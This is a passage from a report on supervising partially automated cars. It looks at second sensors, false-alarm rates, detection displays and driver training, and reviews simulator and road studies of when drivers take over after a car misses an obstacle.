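### Comparing the detector with a second source

If a radar reports something in the lane and the camera software doesn't, one of them is wrong. The car can warn the driver that there may be an object ahead, even if it can't identify it. Unlike a general warning about fog, this tells the driver where to look.

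How well this works depends on how often the two sensors miss the same objects. Suppose a car meets 10,000 objects and its main detector misses 100 of them. A second sensor that finds 95% of those misses leaves five objects unflagged, while one that finds only half leaves 50.

Engineers could easily expect the first result and get the second. Suppose they test the second sensor by itself and find that it detects about 95% of all objects. That figure applies to the objects the main detector misses only if the two sensors fail independently. The invented figures below show what happens if both sensors do badly in poor visibility, even though their failures are independent within each kind of condition.

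| | Clear conditions | Poor visibility | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects met | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Share the main detector misses | 0.2% | 40% | 1% |
| Share of all objects the second sensor finds | 96% | 40% | 95% |
| Objects the main detector misses | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Objects both miss | 1 | 48 | 49 |

The second sensor finds 95% of objects overall, but only about half of those the main detector has missed, because most misses happen in conditions that are difficult for both. The useful test therefore measures how often the second sensor finds objects that the main detector has missed, which requires many recorded misses.

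Glare would probably impair a second camera as well as the first. Radar works better in glare and fog, but it has trouble detecting stationary vehicles. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us," which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

### When most flags are false

As with unnecessary braking, a second sensor's false reports can far outnumber the true ones when real misses are rare. Suppose that for each of the 10,000 objects, the car also passes 20 harmless things that the main detector correctly ignores, such as signs, shadows and overpasses. If the second sensor wrongly flags just 1% of these as obstacles, it produces 2,000 false flags, compared with only 95 true ones even with the better sensor.

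The share of flags that are true is *ms* / (*ms* + *Nf*), where *m* is the main detector's miss rate, *s* is the share of misses the second sensor finds, *N* is the number of harmless things per object, and *f* is the share of harmless things the second sensor flags. Here that is 0.0095 / 0.2095, or about 1 in 22. A driver who met ten objects a day would get about two flags a day and a true one every ten or eleven days. To make half of the flags true, engineers would have to cut the second sensor's false reports from 1% to about 0.05% of harmless things.

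Improving the main detector makes this worse. If the detector missed only 0.1% of objects, the second sensor would correctly flag nine or ten misses but still raise the same 2,000 false flags, so only about 1 flag in 200 would be true. The driver would have more reason to ignore each flag, although each true one would matter as much as before.

When a second sensor gives strong evidence of an obstacle, combining the sensors so that the car can brake by itself is better than telling the driver, and many cars already combine them. Telling the driver makes sense when the evidence is too weak to justify braking, since a false flag does much less harm than a false emergency stop. Flags will therefore mostly concern doubtful cases, so designers can't expect nearly all of them to be true. They can reduce the number by flagging only things in the car's own lane that it would reach within a few seconds,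 though each restriction will also exclude some real obstacles.

### Maps and the driver's gaze

A map can serve as a second source because it shows fixed objects, such as signs and barriers, that the car should detect. If the map shows ten signs along a stretch of road and the camera software finds only four, the car can warn the driver that detection is poor, even if the software has detected no fog or glare. The map won't show a van that broke down ten minutes ago. This method also fails when the map is out of date, and it provides little information on roads with few mapped objects.

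The car could also use a camera to track the driver's eyes. If the driver keeps looking at a point in the lane where the detector has found nothing, the car could report that it has not detected an object there. This could help drivers like those in the Volvo experiments who saw the obstacle early and waited for the car to act.

Using the driver's gaze to find obstacles the car has missed would take much more precise tracking than the Mach-E's system provided in Philadelphia, where it apparently classified a look at a phone as a look through the windshield. At a distance of 100 meters, a three-degree error in the direction of gaze is about five meters, more than the width of a lane. Drivers also look at many things that are not obstacles, such as signs and the horizon, so the car would need a way to avoid responding to every glance. And tracking gaze cannot reveal an obstacle that neither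 the driver nor the car has noticed.

### Reporting misses after the drive

After a drive, a company can check the video for obstacles the car missed or detected late. If the software clearly detects a stopped van at 30 meters, the van was almost certainly there at 100 meters too, so analysts can look for earlier moments when it was visible but undetected. They can run slower, more capable software over the video or have people watch it. The company could then send the driver a short clip with a note that the car had not detected the van until after the driver braked.

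The NTSB did much the same after the Philadelphia crash when it compared the Mach-E's detection log with a picture from the car's camera. It needed both records to identify the miss.

A reviewer can also discard false reports before the driver sees them, which a car cannot do in the three seconds before it reaches an obstacle. But the report arrives too late to help with the obstacle it describes, so it can only change what the driver expects next time.

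After-drive reports also depend on which moments the company saves and examines. Takeovers are the most convenient to examine, but drivers take over for many reasons, and a review limited to takeovers would leave out cases where the car failed to detect a van on the shoulder but passed it safely without the driver stepping in. To find those cases, a company would have to sample ordinary driving as well. When a driver brakes early, analysts can replay the sensor data through the software to estimate whether the car would have braked, though the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

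The reasons drivers give for taking over can be unreliable. In version 14 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla showed a menu after each takeover with the options "Parking," "Navigation," "Critical" and "Other," which stayed on the screen until the driver chose one. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that many owners were so annoyed that they chose "Critical" every time. Tesla dropped the menu in version 15. A company that treated those answers as accurate would have greatly overestimated the number of dangerous failures. The menu also sent information only from the driver to Tesla, so an owner who reported a missed object would not have learned from it what the software had detected.

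A company with a lot of data may still be unable to find the events it needs. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Missed objects that cause no crash would be even harder to find.

An after-drive report could also list the kinds of obstacle the car has not yet encountered. An owner whose car has handled 300 encounters successfully might learn that 290 were with moving vehicles and none was with a vehicle that had already stopped on a fast road. Even if the car had missed nothing, this would correct the impression that a clean record covers every kind of obstacle. A test operator's employer could produce such a report for each software version, since it already has the recordings and employs people to review them. An owner would have to rely on the manufacturer,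 which has less reason to send customers a list of the obstacles their car has missed.

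## Do displays of what the car detects lead to better interventions?

A detection display makes driving safer only if drivers step in sooner, or more often, when the car has missed something. Researchers don't always measure that, and many record where drivers look or ask them afterward how aware they felt and how much they trusted the car. The best evidence is what drivers do when the car actually misses something, because a driver can study a display, praise it and still wait too long. Gaze is weaker evidence because drivers can look toward an obstacle and still hit it, as some of the Volvo drivers did, and questionnaires are weaker still.

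### Hazards with no box around them

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested the case that matters most here, a hazard that the driver can see on the road but that the display leaves out. They had 48 drivers supervise a Level 2 car in a motion simulator. One group saw no graphics. The other three saw graphics drawn over the view of the road: colored boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line marking the path the car planned to take over the next three to five seconds, or both. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

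Six times on a city route, the car failed to respond to a hazard and gave no alarm. Depending on the group, the display drew no box around the hazard, showed the planned path running straight through it, or did both. Three hazards were in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car.

Drivers took over in 186 (85%) of the 218 events in the published summary, with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. The simulator paused at each takeover, and the researchers counted every takeover as a success, however late, so the figures don't show how many hazards the drivers would have avoided.

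The graphics' effect on takeovers is unclear. After the researchers controlled for drivers' self-rated awareness, the display made no significant difference to whether they took over. But drivers with graphics rated their awareness higher, and drivers who gave higher ratings were more likely to take over. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the boxes had a direct effect of 0.01 and an indirect effect, through awareness, of 0.43. The planned path had a direct effect of −0.34 and an indirect effect of 0.33. The totals, 0.44 for the boxes and −0.01 for the path, suggest that the boxes may have helped and that the path made almost no difference overall.

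A total effect of 0.44 would be well worth having, as it is roughly the difference between taking over at 80% of hazards and at 90%. However, the direct effect of the boxes could plausibly be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.70, so the true total could be zero. The awareness ratings are also weak evidence, because drivers gave them after each event, when they knew whether they had caught the failure. But only 12 drivers used each display, and the researchers calculated that they had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. Their failure to find a direct effect is therefore not good evidence that displays don't work.

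Showing the planned path had a clearer effect on trust. In an experiment where trust ratings ran from 0 to 91, drivers who saw the path rated their trust about 16 points higher than drivers without graphics, and those who saw both path and boxes rated it about 21 points higher. The boxes alone did not raise trust significantly. The higher trust is worrying because drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed to deal with a hazard, and they showed no clear gain in takeovers.

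Researchers have staged an object that is visible on the road but missing from the display, but they have not shown that drivers notice it is missing. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian may be reacting to the pedestrian, not to the missing box. Wang and colleagues also had too few drivers to test reliably whether the displays worked differently for visible and hidden hazards, so they did not try. Their result for the boxes therefore combines hazards that drivers could have compared with the display and hazards that nobody could see until late.

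The conditions also favored the display. Every driver had practiced with the graphics and with one silent failure, and then met a failure about every five minutes, whereas an owner may go years without one. A more informative experiment would give people a display that is accurate for several weeks and then fails to show a stopped car in plain view, and would compare their steering and braking with that of drivers without a display.

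Other display research addresses the easier question of whether drivers notice what the car has detected. *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers*, for example, compares three cruise-control displays by how well drivers notice a new vehicle that the system has detected in their path. In that case a symbol appears on the screen, but a display that draws attention well to new symbols may not help a driver notice that one is missing.

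### Displays of the cruise control's limits

Some of a car's limits can be calculated exactly, and displays of these limits have had more encouraging results. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) describes a display for a cruise control system that could brake at no more than 0.28 g, about a third of the car's full braking power. The display shows a yellow shape that changes as the car approaches the vehicle ahead. Fixed dashed lines mark where the closing speed and distance would require more braking than the system can supply, so the driver can watch the shape approach the limit instead of waiting for an alarm.

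The display can also signal one kind of missed object. In the simulator, heavy rain sometimes blocked the radar for up to about five seconds, and the car sped up toward 55 mph because it no longer detected the vehicle ahead. The yellow shape faded toward gray as the rain got heavier, and it froze whenever the radar lost the vehicle. This is a useful clue because the shape can freeze without the system detecting its own failure, but the driver has to notice that the shape has stopped moving.

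Seppelt and Lee gave 24 drivers either this display or none. On each drive with cruise control, it failed up to 44 times, about once every 16 seconds during rain or heavy traffic. Across both groups, drivers used the cruise control less when the failures were worse. They also relied on it more while conditions were deteriorating than while they were improving, even when the failures were equally bad. Their reliance seems to have followed the failures they had just seen, so they were most exposed when rain or heavy traffic began.

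*Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) compared continuous information about the cruise control's limits with separate warnings in two later experiments with 48 drivers. Drivers with continuous information relied on the system more appropriately, understood it better and more often acted before a failure. A display that combined pictures and sound worked better than either alone. These results are stronger evidence than ratings of trust because they describe what drivers did. They also fit the explanation of why supervisors react late, since a driver who can see the remaining braking capacity shrink can stop relying on the car before its failure becomes obvious through the windshield.

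Warnings can also work when the system detects that it has reached a limit. In a study published by NHTSA, drivers got a warning when they needed more braking than cruise control could provide, and they generally took over effectively. One of the four versions of the warning combined a light, a sound, a vibrating seat and a pulse of the brakes, but the extra signals did not help. This was the only version with which drivers braked later in severe events than people driving without cruise control. *Designing An Informative Interface for Transfer of Control* tested 42 people in seven scenarios with one of three Level 2 dashboards. Drivers were more aware of their situation when the request to take back control combined a picture and a sound, and information about the shape of the road ahead could improve how they took over.

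None of this applies easily to a stopped car that the sensors never detect, because both the yellow shape and the warning about insufficient braking depend on detecting a vehicle.

### A limitation light that taught drivers little

Manser, Campbell and colleagues, one of whom works at NHTSA, tested a simpler display, a status icon, in *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*. Each of the 48 participants took four 15-minute drives in a simulator, two with a Level 3 car and two with a better-performing Level 4 car. Half the participants saw an icon that was green whenever the automation was on. For the other half, the icon also turned yellow and flashed, with two beeps, when the car had trouble with something such as faded lane lines or a motorcycle ahead.

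People who got the extra message answered questions about the car with almost the same accuracy as those who didn't, and trusted it almost the same amount. With only 24 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points. A training video before the drives had done more, as the average score rose from 44% to 61% after it.

This particular message might have failed for two reasons. The icon looked the same whatever the problem was, so drivers learned that the car had a problem but not which one. In the Level 3 drives, the car also wobbled in its lane or followed the motorcycle too closely, which drivers without the message could see for themselves. The result is evidence against a general limitation light, but not against every display of limits.

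It also comes entirely from questionnaires. On one of the Level 3 drives, the car went straight where the road curved, and the group with the extra messages got a request to take over. Manser and colleagues left the drivers' responses to that failure for later publications. A driver who scores no better on a test about the car might still take the wheel sooner after hearing two beeps.

### Why better-informed drivers can wait longer

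In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019), more information led drivers to act later. The experiment used spoken messages, whereas Beller and colleagues and Helldin and colleagues had earlier studied graphic displays of the car's uncertainty. Thirty people supervised a simulated car at 70 mph on a highway with no other moving traffic, while searching a touchscreen for the letter Q among O's. In each of three ten-minute sessions, they encountered four stopped vehicles, two or three of which were in the driver's lane. The car could not steer around these, so the driver had to take control.

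In one session the car gave no messages. In another, a voice announced "Stopped vehicle ahead" five seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. In the third, the announcement came 6.5 seconds before, and at five seconds the voice added "Take control now" or "No action needed," depending on the stopped vehicle's lane.

| | No message | Announcement only | Announcement and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
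| Time to take control after the vehicle came into view | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |
| Distance from the vehicle before changing lanes | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |
| The same distance in seconds at 70 mph | 3.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.7 s |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Trust score | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |

Drivers let the car come significantly closer before intervening when they got the instruction than when they got only the announcement. They intervened at 85 meters with the instruction and at 97 meters without any message, but this difference was not significant. The experiment therefore shows that a fuller message can delay drivers compared with a shorter one, but not that messages delay them compared with no message.

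The times suggest that drivers were waiting for the instruction. It came about nine seconds after the vehicle appeared, and drivers took control on average about a second later. In the session with the announcement alone, which also came at about nine seconds, drivers took control on average a second before it. Petersen and colleagues had not expected drivers to act earliest in that session. Perhaps drivers checked which lane the vehicle was in because they knew they would not be told.

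Waiting to change lanes was sensible in this simulator. Drivers earned a point for each letter task, lost 15 points if they came within 76 meters of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and lost 25 if they hit it or triggered the automatic emergency brakes. The best scorers won cash. A driver who changed lanes at 80 meters had more time for the letters than one who changed at 130, and lost no points. The messages also never failed. At 70 mph a car needs about 50 meters to stop at 1 g, so at 85 meters a driver still had about a second to start braking. But 85 meters is an average, and the published standard error implies that drivers' distances typically varied by something like 60 meters, so some drivers probably came much closer.

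The same habit is dangerous in a car that can fail to detect the vehicle, because a driver who has learned to wait for "Take control now" will also wait when the message isn't coming. People also watched the road less with either kind of message, for about an eighth of the time compared with nearly a fifth without messages, and this difference was significant.

Whether the messages do more good than harm depends on when the car needs its driver's help. In a hypothetical example, drivers without messages might fail to act at 2% of the stopped vehicles in their lane. With messages, they might fail at 0.5% of the vehicles the car announces, but at 10% of those it doesn't. If the car needs the driver's help with every stopped vehicle, the messages reduce failures as long as the car announces more than about 84% of these vehicles. In Petersen's simulator, the car announced every stopped vehicle.

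A Level 2 car that brakes by itself for the vehicles it detects, however, needs the driver mainly for the ones it misses, and the failure rate for those rose from 2% to 10%. The improvement for announced vehicles prevents few collisions, because the car would have braked for most of them anyway. Messages would make more sense for vehicles that the car detects but will not brake for.

*Influences of Different Traffic Information on Driver Behaviors* (Yang, Saito and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar delay with a detection display. Drivers in a simulator supervised a Level 2 car as it met oncoming vehicles at intersections. When the car displayed only what it was detecting, drivers took over closer to the oncoming vehicle than when it displayed nothing. A notice of an upcoming intersection, shown alone, had the same effect. When the car displayed both, drivers took over at a greater distance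 than with no information, and felt safer.

This comparison is closer to a real detection display than Petersen's, and it does include a group of drives without any information. It suggests that a display of detected objects can encourage drivers to leave a developing conflict to the car. It's less obvious why adding the notice reversed this effect, since the notice alone did harm. Perhaps the notice reminded drivers that they might have to act soon, while the display helped them see what they might have to act on. However, the oncoming vehicles were a hazard for the driver to manage, and the experiment does not show what happens when the display omits such a hazard.

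Displays can also lead drivers to intervene less often, which is usually the aim. Hager, Sabry and colleagues (2026), in *In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning*, tested a display for drivers supervising a car in a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow each other closely. The display continuously showed the system's state and the distance between vehicles. While the platoon was working properly, drivers intervened about 80% more often without the display. Those interventions were unnecessary and can disturb the vehicles behind, so preventing them is a benefit. But a driver who relies on the display in this way could also fail to intervene when it wrongly shows that everything is normal. To tell whether a display helps drivers recognize when they need to intervene, researchers have to count both the unnecessary and the necessary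 interventions it prevents.

### Distraction and false warnings

A common objection is that drivers will watch the display instead of the road. The drop in Petersen's experiment cannot settle this, because the messages were spoken and the drivers were looking at letters on a touchscreen, a task that earned them money. It does show that even a system with nothing to look at can lead drivers to take their eyes off the road by making them feel that they needn't check, and putting graphics on the windshield wouldn't prevent that.

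A display may also show drivers too much. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, drivers who saw both boxes and the planned path rated their awareness significantly lower than drivers who saw only boxes. In principle the combined display was the most informative, since a path running through an object with no box around it shows both that the car has not detected the object and that it plans to drive through it. The researchers suggest that the extra graphics may have overloaded drivers or got in their way. This evidence comes from questionnaires, and takeovers did not differ significantly, but it is a reason not to assume that drivers can use everything a display shows.

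The other objection is that drivers will ignore warnings that are usually false. Two of the experiments happened to include messages that required no action from the driver. When Petersen's drivers heard only "Stopped vehicle ahead," between a quarter and half of the announcements in a session concerned vehicles in the other lane. The drivers did not start ignoring the stopped vehicles, and they took control earliest in that session. In Manser's Level 4 drives, the yellow icon flashed even though the car kept driving well, and trust was no lower in the group that saw it.

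Both results offer only weak reassurance. Petersen's drivers heard four announcements in ten minutes and lost points if they ignored a vehicle in their lane, while Manser's drivers did not have to respond to the icon. The hypothetical second sensor described earlier would give an owner hundreds of false flags in the first year, about 20 for each real miss. No driver in these experiments experienced nearly that many false warnings.

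## Can training correct what supervisors expect?

An instructor can tell drivers about obstacles that the car will never detect and so can't show on a screen. But drivers then have to remember the lesson months later, recognize the situation at speed, and act before the car has given any sign of failing. A test taken straight after the lesson measures little of this.

Researchers and carmakers have tried several kinds of training, and each could correct a different mistake.

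| Training | What drivers do | Mistaken belief it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's manual | Read about the controls, sensors and warnings | The system does whatever its name suggests |
| List of limitations | Read or watch a list of situations the car can't handle | A car that handles one kind of obstacle handles them all |
| Responsibility training | Learn that the car is fallible and that they must avoid collisions themselves | Watching for hazards is now partly the car's job |
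| Video examples | Judge filmed road scenes and get the right answer after each | A road that is easy for a person is easy for the car |
| Practice with failures | Supervise a car that fails on purpose, usually in a simulator | There will always be time to take over |

In the Volvo class, drivers learned that the car did not detect objects on the road, yet 16 of the 60 drivers hit an object. Correct answers after a lesson are therefore weak evidence that drivers will act on what they learned.

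### What drivers learn from the manual

Most owners get no training beyond the manual, and many don't read it. *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?* (Merriman, Revell and Plant, 2023) cites a survey in which 150 of 365 drivers (41%) had not read their manual, and the others had read about half of it on average. A manual can also omit an important limit, as Ford's did with its 65 mph rule.

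People who do read about a system learn something from it. In *How Does Training Influence Use and Understanding of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, Pradhan, Hungund and colleagues tested 24 people in Massachusetts who knew little or nothing about adaptive cruise control. One group read simplified extracts from owner's manuals. Another studied a diagram with a circle for each state of the system, such as on or off, and lines showing which control led from one state to the next. A third read about unrelated warning systems.

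Everyone answered 75 questions about cruise control before and after the training. The average score across all three groups rose from 54 to 65 out of 100, or about one standard deviation. The gain was significant for the people who read the extracts and for those who studied the diagram, but not for those who read about other systems. The type of training had no significant effect overall, though an experiment with 24 people could easily have missed a real effect.

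The participants then drove in a simulator for about ten minutes while a recorded voice asked them questions such as whether cruise control was active. The manual readers answered 85% of the questions correctly, the diagram group 77% and the third group 71%. Pradhan and colleagues write in their abstract that trained drivers were more aware of the system's state, but this difference was not significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in how quickly or accurately they operated the controls. The researchers think the questions and tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The car never missed an obstacle, so the experiment tested whether drivers had learned facts about the system but not whether they would brake when needed.

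Some evidence suggests that reading can also change what drivers do. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) describes a study by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey of people who had just bought a car with adaptive cruise control. After six months of using it, these owners knew more about the system than untrained novices, but less than novices given training based on a manual. All three groups then drove in a simulator, where they had to take over control of the speed in several events. The trained novices took over fastest, followed by the owners and then the untrained novices.

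### Learning to judge a road as the car would

Drivers often judge a road by how easy it looks to them. When Merriman and colleagues showed 96 people a clip of a road with poor lane markings, 92 thought it was safe to switch on the automation, for reasons such as light traffic and good visibility. Another two noticed the worn markings and thought it was safe anyway.

These drivers were learning about an imaginary car that could drive itself reliably on dry motorways at 50 to 70 mph, but not in fog or bright sunlight, or where there were potholes or obstacles. The researchers paired them by age, by how far they felt in control of what happened to them on the road, and where possible by gender. Both drivers in each pair read a nine-page manual, and one also watched 20 clips of ordinary driving. After each clip, that driver said whether it would be safe to switch on the automation and why, then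 read an explanation of what they should have noticed.

Both groups took a test of 20 other clips before the training and another afterward. The manual readers' average score rose from 11.1 to 13.9, while the video group's rose from 9.8 to 17.8. The difference between these gains was 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for a training study.

However, 17 of the 20 clips showed unsafe conditions in the training and in each test. Someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 17 on a test, so part of the video group's gain may come from learning that the answer was usually no. They seem to have learned more than this, because 39 of the 48 now cited poor lane markings in their explanations as a reason to leave the automation off, compared with 24 of the 48 manual readers. Trust in automation fell slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

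The drivers only answered questions about clips, and could take as long as they liked. In their other study, *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023) had 45 people make the same kind of decision while driving in a simulator. Fifteen got only a short spoken description of the car, 15 read the manual, and 15 took a training package that combined the video clips with an acronym, RUDPA, for the steps of switching on the automation: recognize, understand, decide, prepare, act.

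Each person drove five times on a simulated motorway. After 30 seconds, an alert showed that the automation was available, and the driver had two minutes to decide whether to switch it on. Conditions were suitable for the automation on two of the drives. The other three had potholes, glare from a lamp pointed at the screen, or obstacles such as tires, barrels and traffic cones.

| Drivers who switched on the automation | No training | Manual | Training package |
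|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Obstacles in the lane | 6 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Potholes | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| All unsuitable drives | 29 of 45 | 14 of 45 | 15 of 45 |
| All suitable drives | 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

Both kinds of training halved the number of unsafe decisions. Drivers averaged 2.9 correct decisions out of 5 without training, 3.7 with the manual and 3.8 with the package. The gap between trained and untrained drivers is large by the usual statistical standards. The package group also used the automation on suitable drives as often as the untrained group, so they had not simply learned to refuse it.

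Most of the improvement was in glare. Many untrained drivers believed that the car could see whatever they could, or that its sensors would see better than they did. That belief is easy to correct because it concerns one fact, and the glare was visible throughout the drive. Training helped much less with potholes. None of the ten package drivers who switched on the automation where there were potholes mentioned the road surface. They may not have noticed it, and people can't apply a rule about a hazard they haven't seen.

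The drives with obstacles are the closest to the problem of a missed object. The package group made three errors and the untrained group made six, but with only 15 drivers in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the drivers who made this mistake had seen the first obstacle, and most of them switched on the automation after passing it, without expecting another. Two untrained drivers thought the car would cope as a person would, a reason no trained driver gave.

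Oddly, the videos were much better than the manual on the clip tests but no better in the simulator. The package did make the decisions feel less mentally demanding, and drivers who used it mentioned more of the relevant conditions when they explained their choices. But the simulator drives required people to notice hazards while controlling a car, and extra knowledge about hazards can't help with that. The manual also had an advantage it lacks in ordinary life, because everyone given it read it just before the test. Merriman and colleagues set aside 45 minutes for reading it, though most people finished in about 15. Of the participants who said they had read their own car's manual, only 10% had read all of it.

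Both studies provide only indirect evidence about missed obstacles, because they taught people when to switch the automation on. The driver in the simulator was in control of the car and had two minutes to think, whereas a supervisor whose car has missed a stopped van has seconds to override a car that seems to be driving normally. Leaving the automation off in glare does help, because the driver then doesn't have to supervise it when it is likely to miss things. But a car can also miss a stopped vehicle on a straight, dry highway. Training of this kind presents such roads as the right place to use automation, and might even strengthen the belief that the car will brake there.

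### Responsibility instead of limits

DeGuzman doubts that drivers should be learning their systems' limits at all. She began with an online survey of 102 owners of cars with adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance and 262 people who had never used either. The owners knew no more than the non-users about what the systems could and couldn't do. Among non-users, knowledge of the systems predicted trust in them, and trust predicted willingness to do other things at the wheel. Among owners, trust still predicted this willingness, but knowledge did not significantly predict either. A survey can't establish cause, but these results give little reason to expect that teaching owners more facts would change how they supervise.

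DeGuzman then made two kinds of training video. One covered the systems' limitations, and the other covered the driver's responsibility, with the message that the systems are fallible and that drivers must always pay attention and should not rely on the car for evasive maneuvers. In an online study, she found few differences between the two, and those in the measured results favored the responsibility video. The limitations video also left some people without experience less interested in using the systems.

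Her simulator study is more useful because she measured what drivers did. She compared responsibility training and limitations training with no training, and gave every driver, trained or not, a system that alerted them when they looked away for too long. Drivers given responsibility training looked away for long periods less often and took over sooner when a potential conflict developed. Limitations training did not have these benefits. So teaching responsibility improved behavior beyond what the alerts achieved. The Merriman and Massachusetts studies could not show this for any kind of training while a car was driving itself.

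The responsibility training covers what the car will do as well as what the driver must do, so this result need not conflict with the AAA Foundation experiment, in which almost everyone knew that they had to watch the road and many still overestimated what the car would do. Someone who accepts that the car won't swerve or brake hard to save them has no reason to wait for it to do so. But ordinary driving seems to contradict this lesson, because on most days the car does slow down for the vehicle ahead. Some of the Volvo drivers apparently gave more weight to half an hour of faultless driving than to the instructors' warning.

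### How many limits can a driver learn?

One argument against lists is that they are long. DeGuzman's questionnaire had 51 items on cruise control and 38 on lane keeping, all drawn from earlier questionnaires and owner's manuals. Casner and Hutchins, who compare supervising drivers with airline pilots, recommend training on at least 26 topics, including people's own limits as well as the car's. Airlines first added text about automation to pilots' manuals, but Casner and Hutchins say this proved impractical because there was too much to remember and pilots were unlikely to look things up often. Drivers have less training than pilots, and nobody makes them study. A software update is also likely to make a long list out of date.

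Those who disagree reply that a driver who has learned only to be careful doesn't know what to be careful about. DeGuzman's own review includes evidence for this view. In a 2015 simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, drivers who knew that cruise control did not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they met one. In a study by Körber and colleagues, drivers whose training played down the limits of an automated system trusted it more than drivers whose training gave the limits more emphasis, and took longer to take over when a stationary vehicle blocked the road. The untrained drivers in the glare experiment are another example, because telling them to take responsibility would not have taught them that a low sun affects a camera differently from a person.

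Both sides have a point because they are trying to prevent different errors. The responsibility training aims to produce drivers who never wait for the car to brake, and such drivers don't need to know its limits. But few people can keep this up for years in a car that nearly always brakes. A driver who has begun to wait could stop waiting if they know that their car may ignore a vehicle that has been standing still since it came into view.

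That is a reason to teach very few limits along with the responsibility. A limit is worth including if it could kill someone, the driver can recognize the situation through the windshield, and everyday driving doesn't reveal it. Stationary vehicles on fast roads meet all three conditions. Faded lane markings mostly don't, because the car soon wanders and the driver can feel it. The confidence level at which the software starts braking doesn't qualify, since the driver can't observe it. Explaining how the system works doesn't seem to help. DeGuzman cites an experiment by Boelhouwer and colleagues in which drivers who had learned how the sensors worked and how far they reached were no better at deciding when to take over. They probably could not apply this knowledge quickly enough.

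Training on a few limits chosen this way might work better than the usual long list, but DeGuzman's comparison doesn't test this. In one study she describes, Zheng and colleagues added information about the driver's role to basic training that covered limitations. Their drivers then used cruise control more of the time. This shows that the training didn't discourage them from using the system, but it doesn't show that they supervised it better.

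### When the training contradicts the car

The trainers in these studies generally described the car correctly. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (2021), Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin misled half of their 96 drivers at Virginia Tech to separate the effect of what drivers hear about the car from the effect of what it does.

All the drivers used the same modified Infiniti. Half heard from a video and an instructor that its steering would need their help only "in rare circumstances," and the other half heard that they would "likely need to intervene." The car steered well for half of each group, but for the others it weaved between the lane lines and could not follow curves. The researchers described the cruise control the same way to everyone, so the experiment tests beliefs about steering, not about braking for obstacles.

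On a 36-mile drive on public roads, drivers who had heard the favorable description were more likely than those who had heard the cautious one to have their hands off the wheel for most of the sampled time. Their odds of doing so were 3.1 times as high. For example, if a quarter of the drivers with the cautious description did this, about half of those with the favorable one would. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 9.3), so the true effect could be negligible or very large. How well the car steered made no significant difference to where drivers kept their hands, even though they had about 45 minutes to observe its steering.

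The drivers then followed other vehicles at 40 mph on a test track and were free to text or watch videos. Halfway through, something went wrong without any alert. For half the drivers, a researcher with hidden controls in the back seat steered the car across the right-hand lane line. For the rest, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed another that had braked sharply from 40 to 20 mph. Just before this, the drivers given the favorable description were again more likely to have their hands off the wheel, by about the same margin. But the descriptions had no significant effect on how soon the situation was resolved.

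This doesn't show that expectations are harmless. The researchers treated the event with the slowed vehicle as resolved once the cruise control had matched its speed, even if the driver had done nothing, so the measure partly reflects how well the car braked. Several drivers in that event were watching the road but chose not to brake, and they told the researchers they had wanted to "see what the car would do." Waiting was reasonable in this case because the cruise control could handle the slowed vehicle. A driver behind a stationary vehicle might have no way of telling that waiting was a mistake.

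### Practice with failures

The surprise on the track seems to have changed the Virginia Tech drivers more than the training had. Afterward, the odds that they would keep their hands off the wheel most of the time fell by half. The share of time they looked away from the road fell by 3.2 percentage points overall and by 8 points when they had a video to watch. Both changes occurred even though Russell and colleagues had told the drivers that no other surprise was planned. The drivers' trust ratings did not change significantly, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the failure's effect.

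Every driver experienced a surprise, so there was no comparison group without one, and some of the change may have come from practice or from boredom with the videos. No driver faced a second failure, so it is unclear whether watching more carefully would have led them to brake sooner. The Delft and Volvo experiments suggest that this would depend on how similar the second failure was to the first.

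Researchers have also built practice into training for ordinary drivers. In an experiment by Krampell and colleagues, people who combined a manual with videos and interactive simulator exercises were less likely to overestimate their own knowledge than people who only read the manual. They also said they would be more inclined to take over when the situation required it, but the researchers did not test whether they did. Sportillo and colleagues measured reactions to take-over requests. Merriman and colleagues report that, in that study, drivers aged 56 and over reacted slowest when they had trained by video, but about as fast as drivers under 36 when they had trained with augmented reality. This is evidence that practice can help people respond to a take-over request, but in a silent failure the car makes no request.

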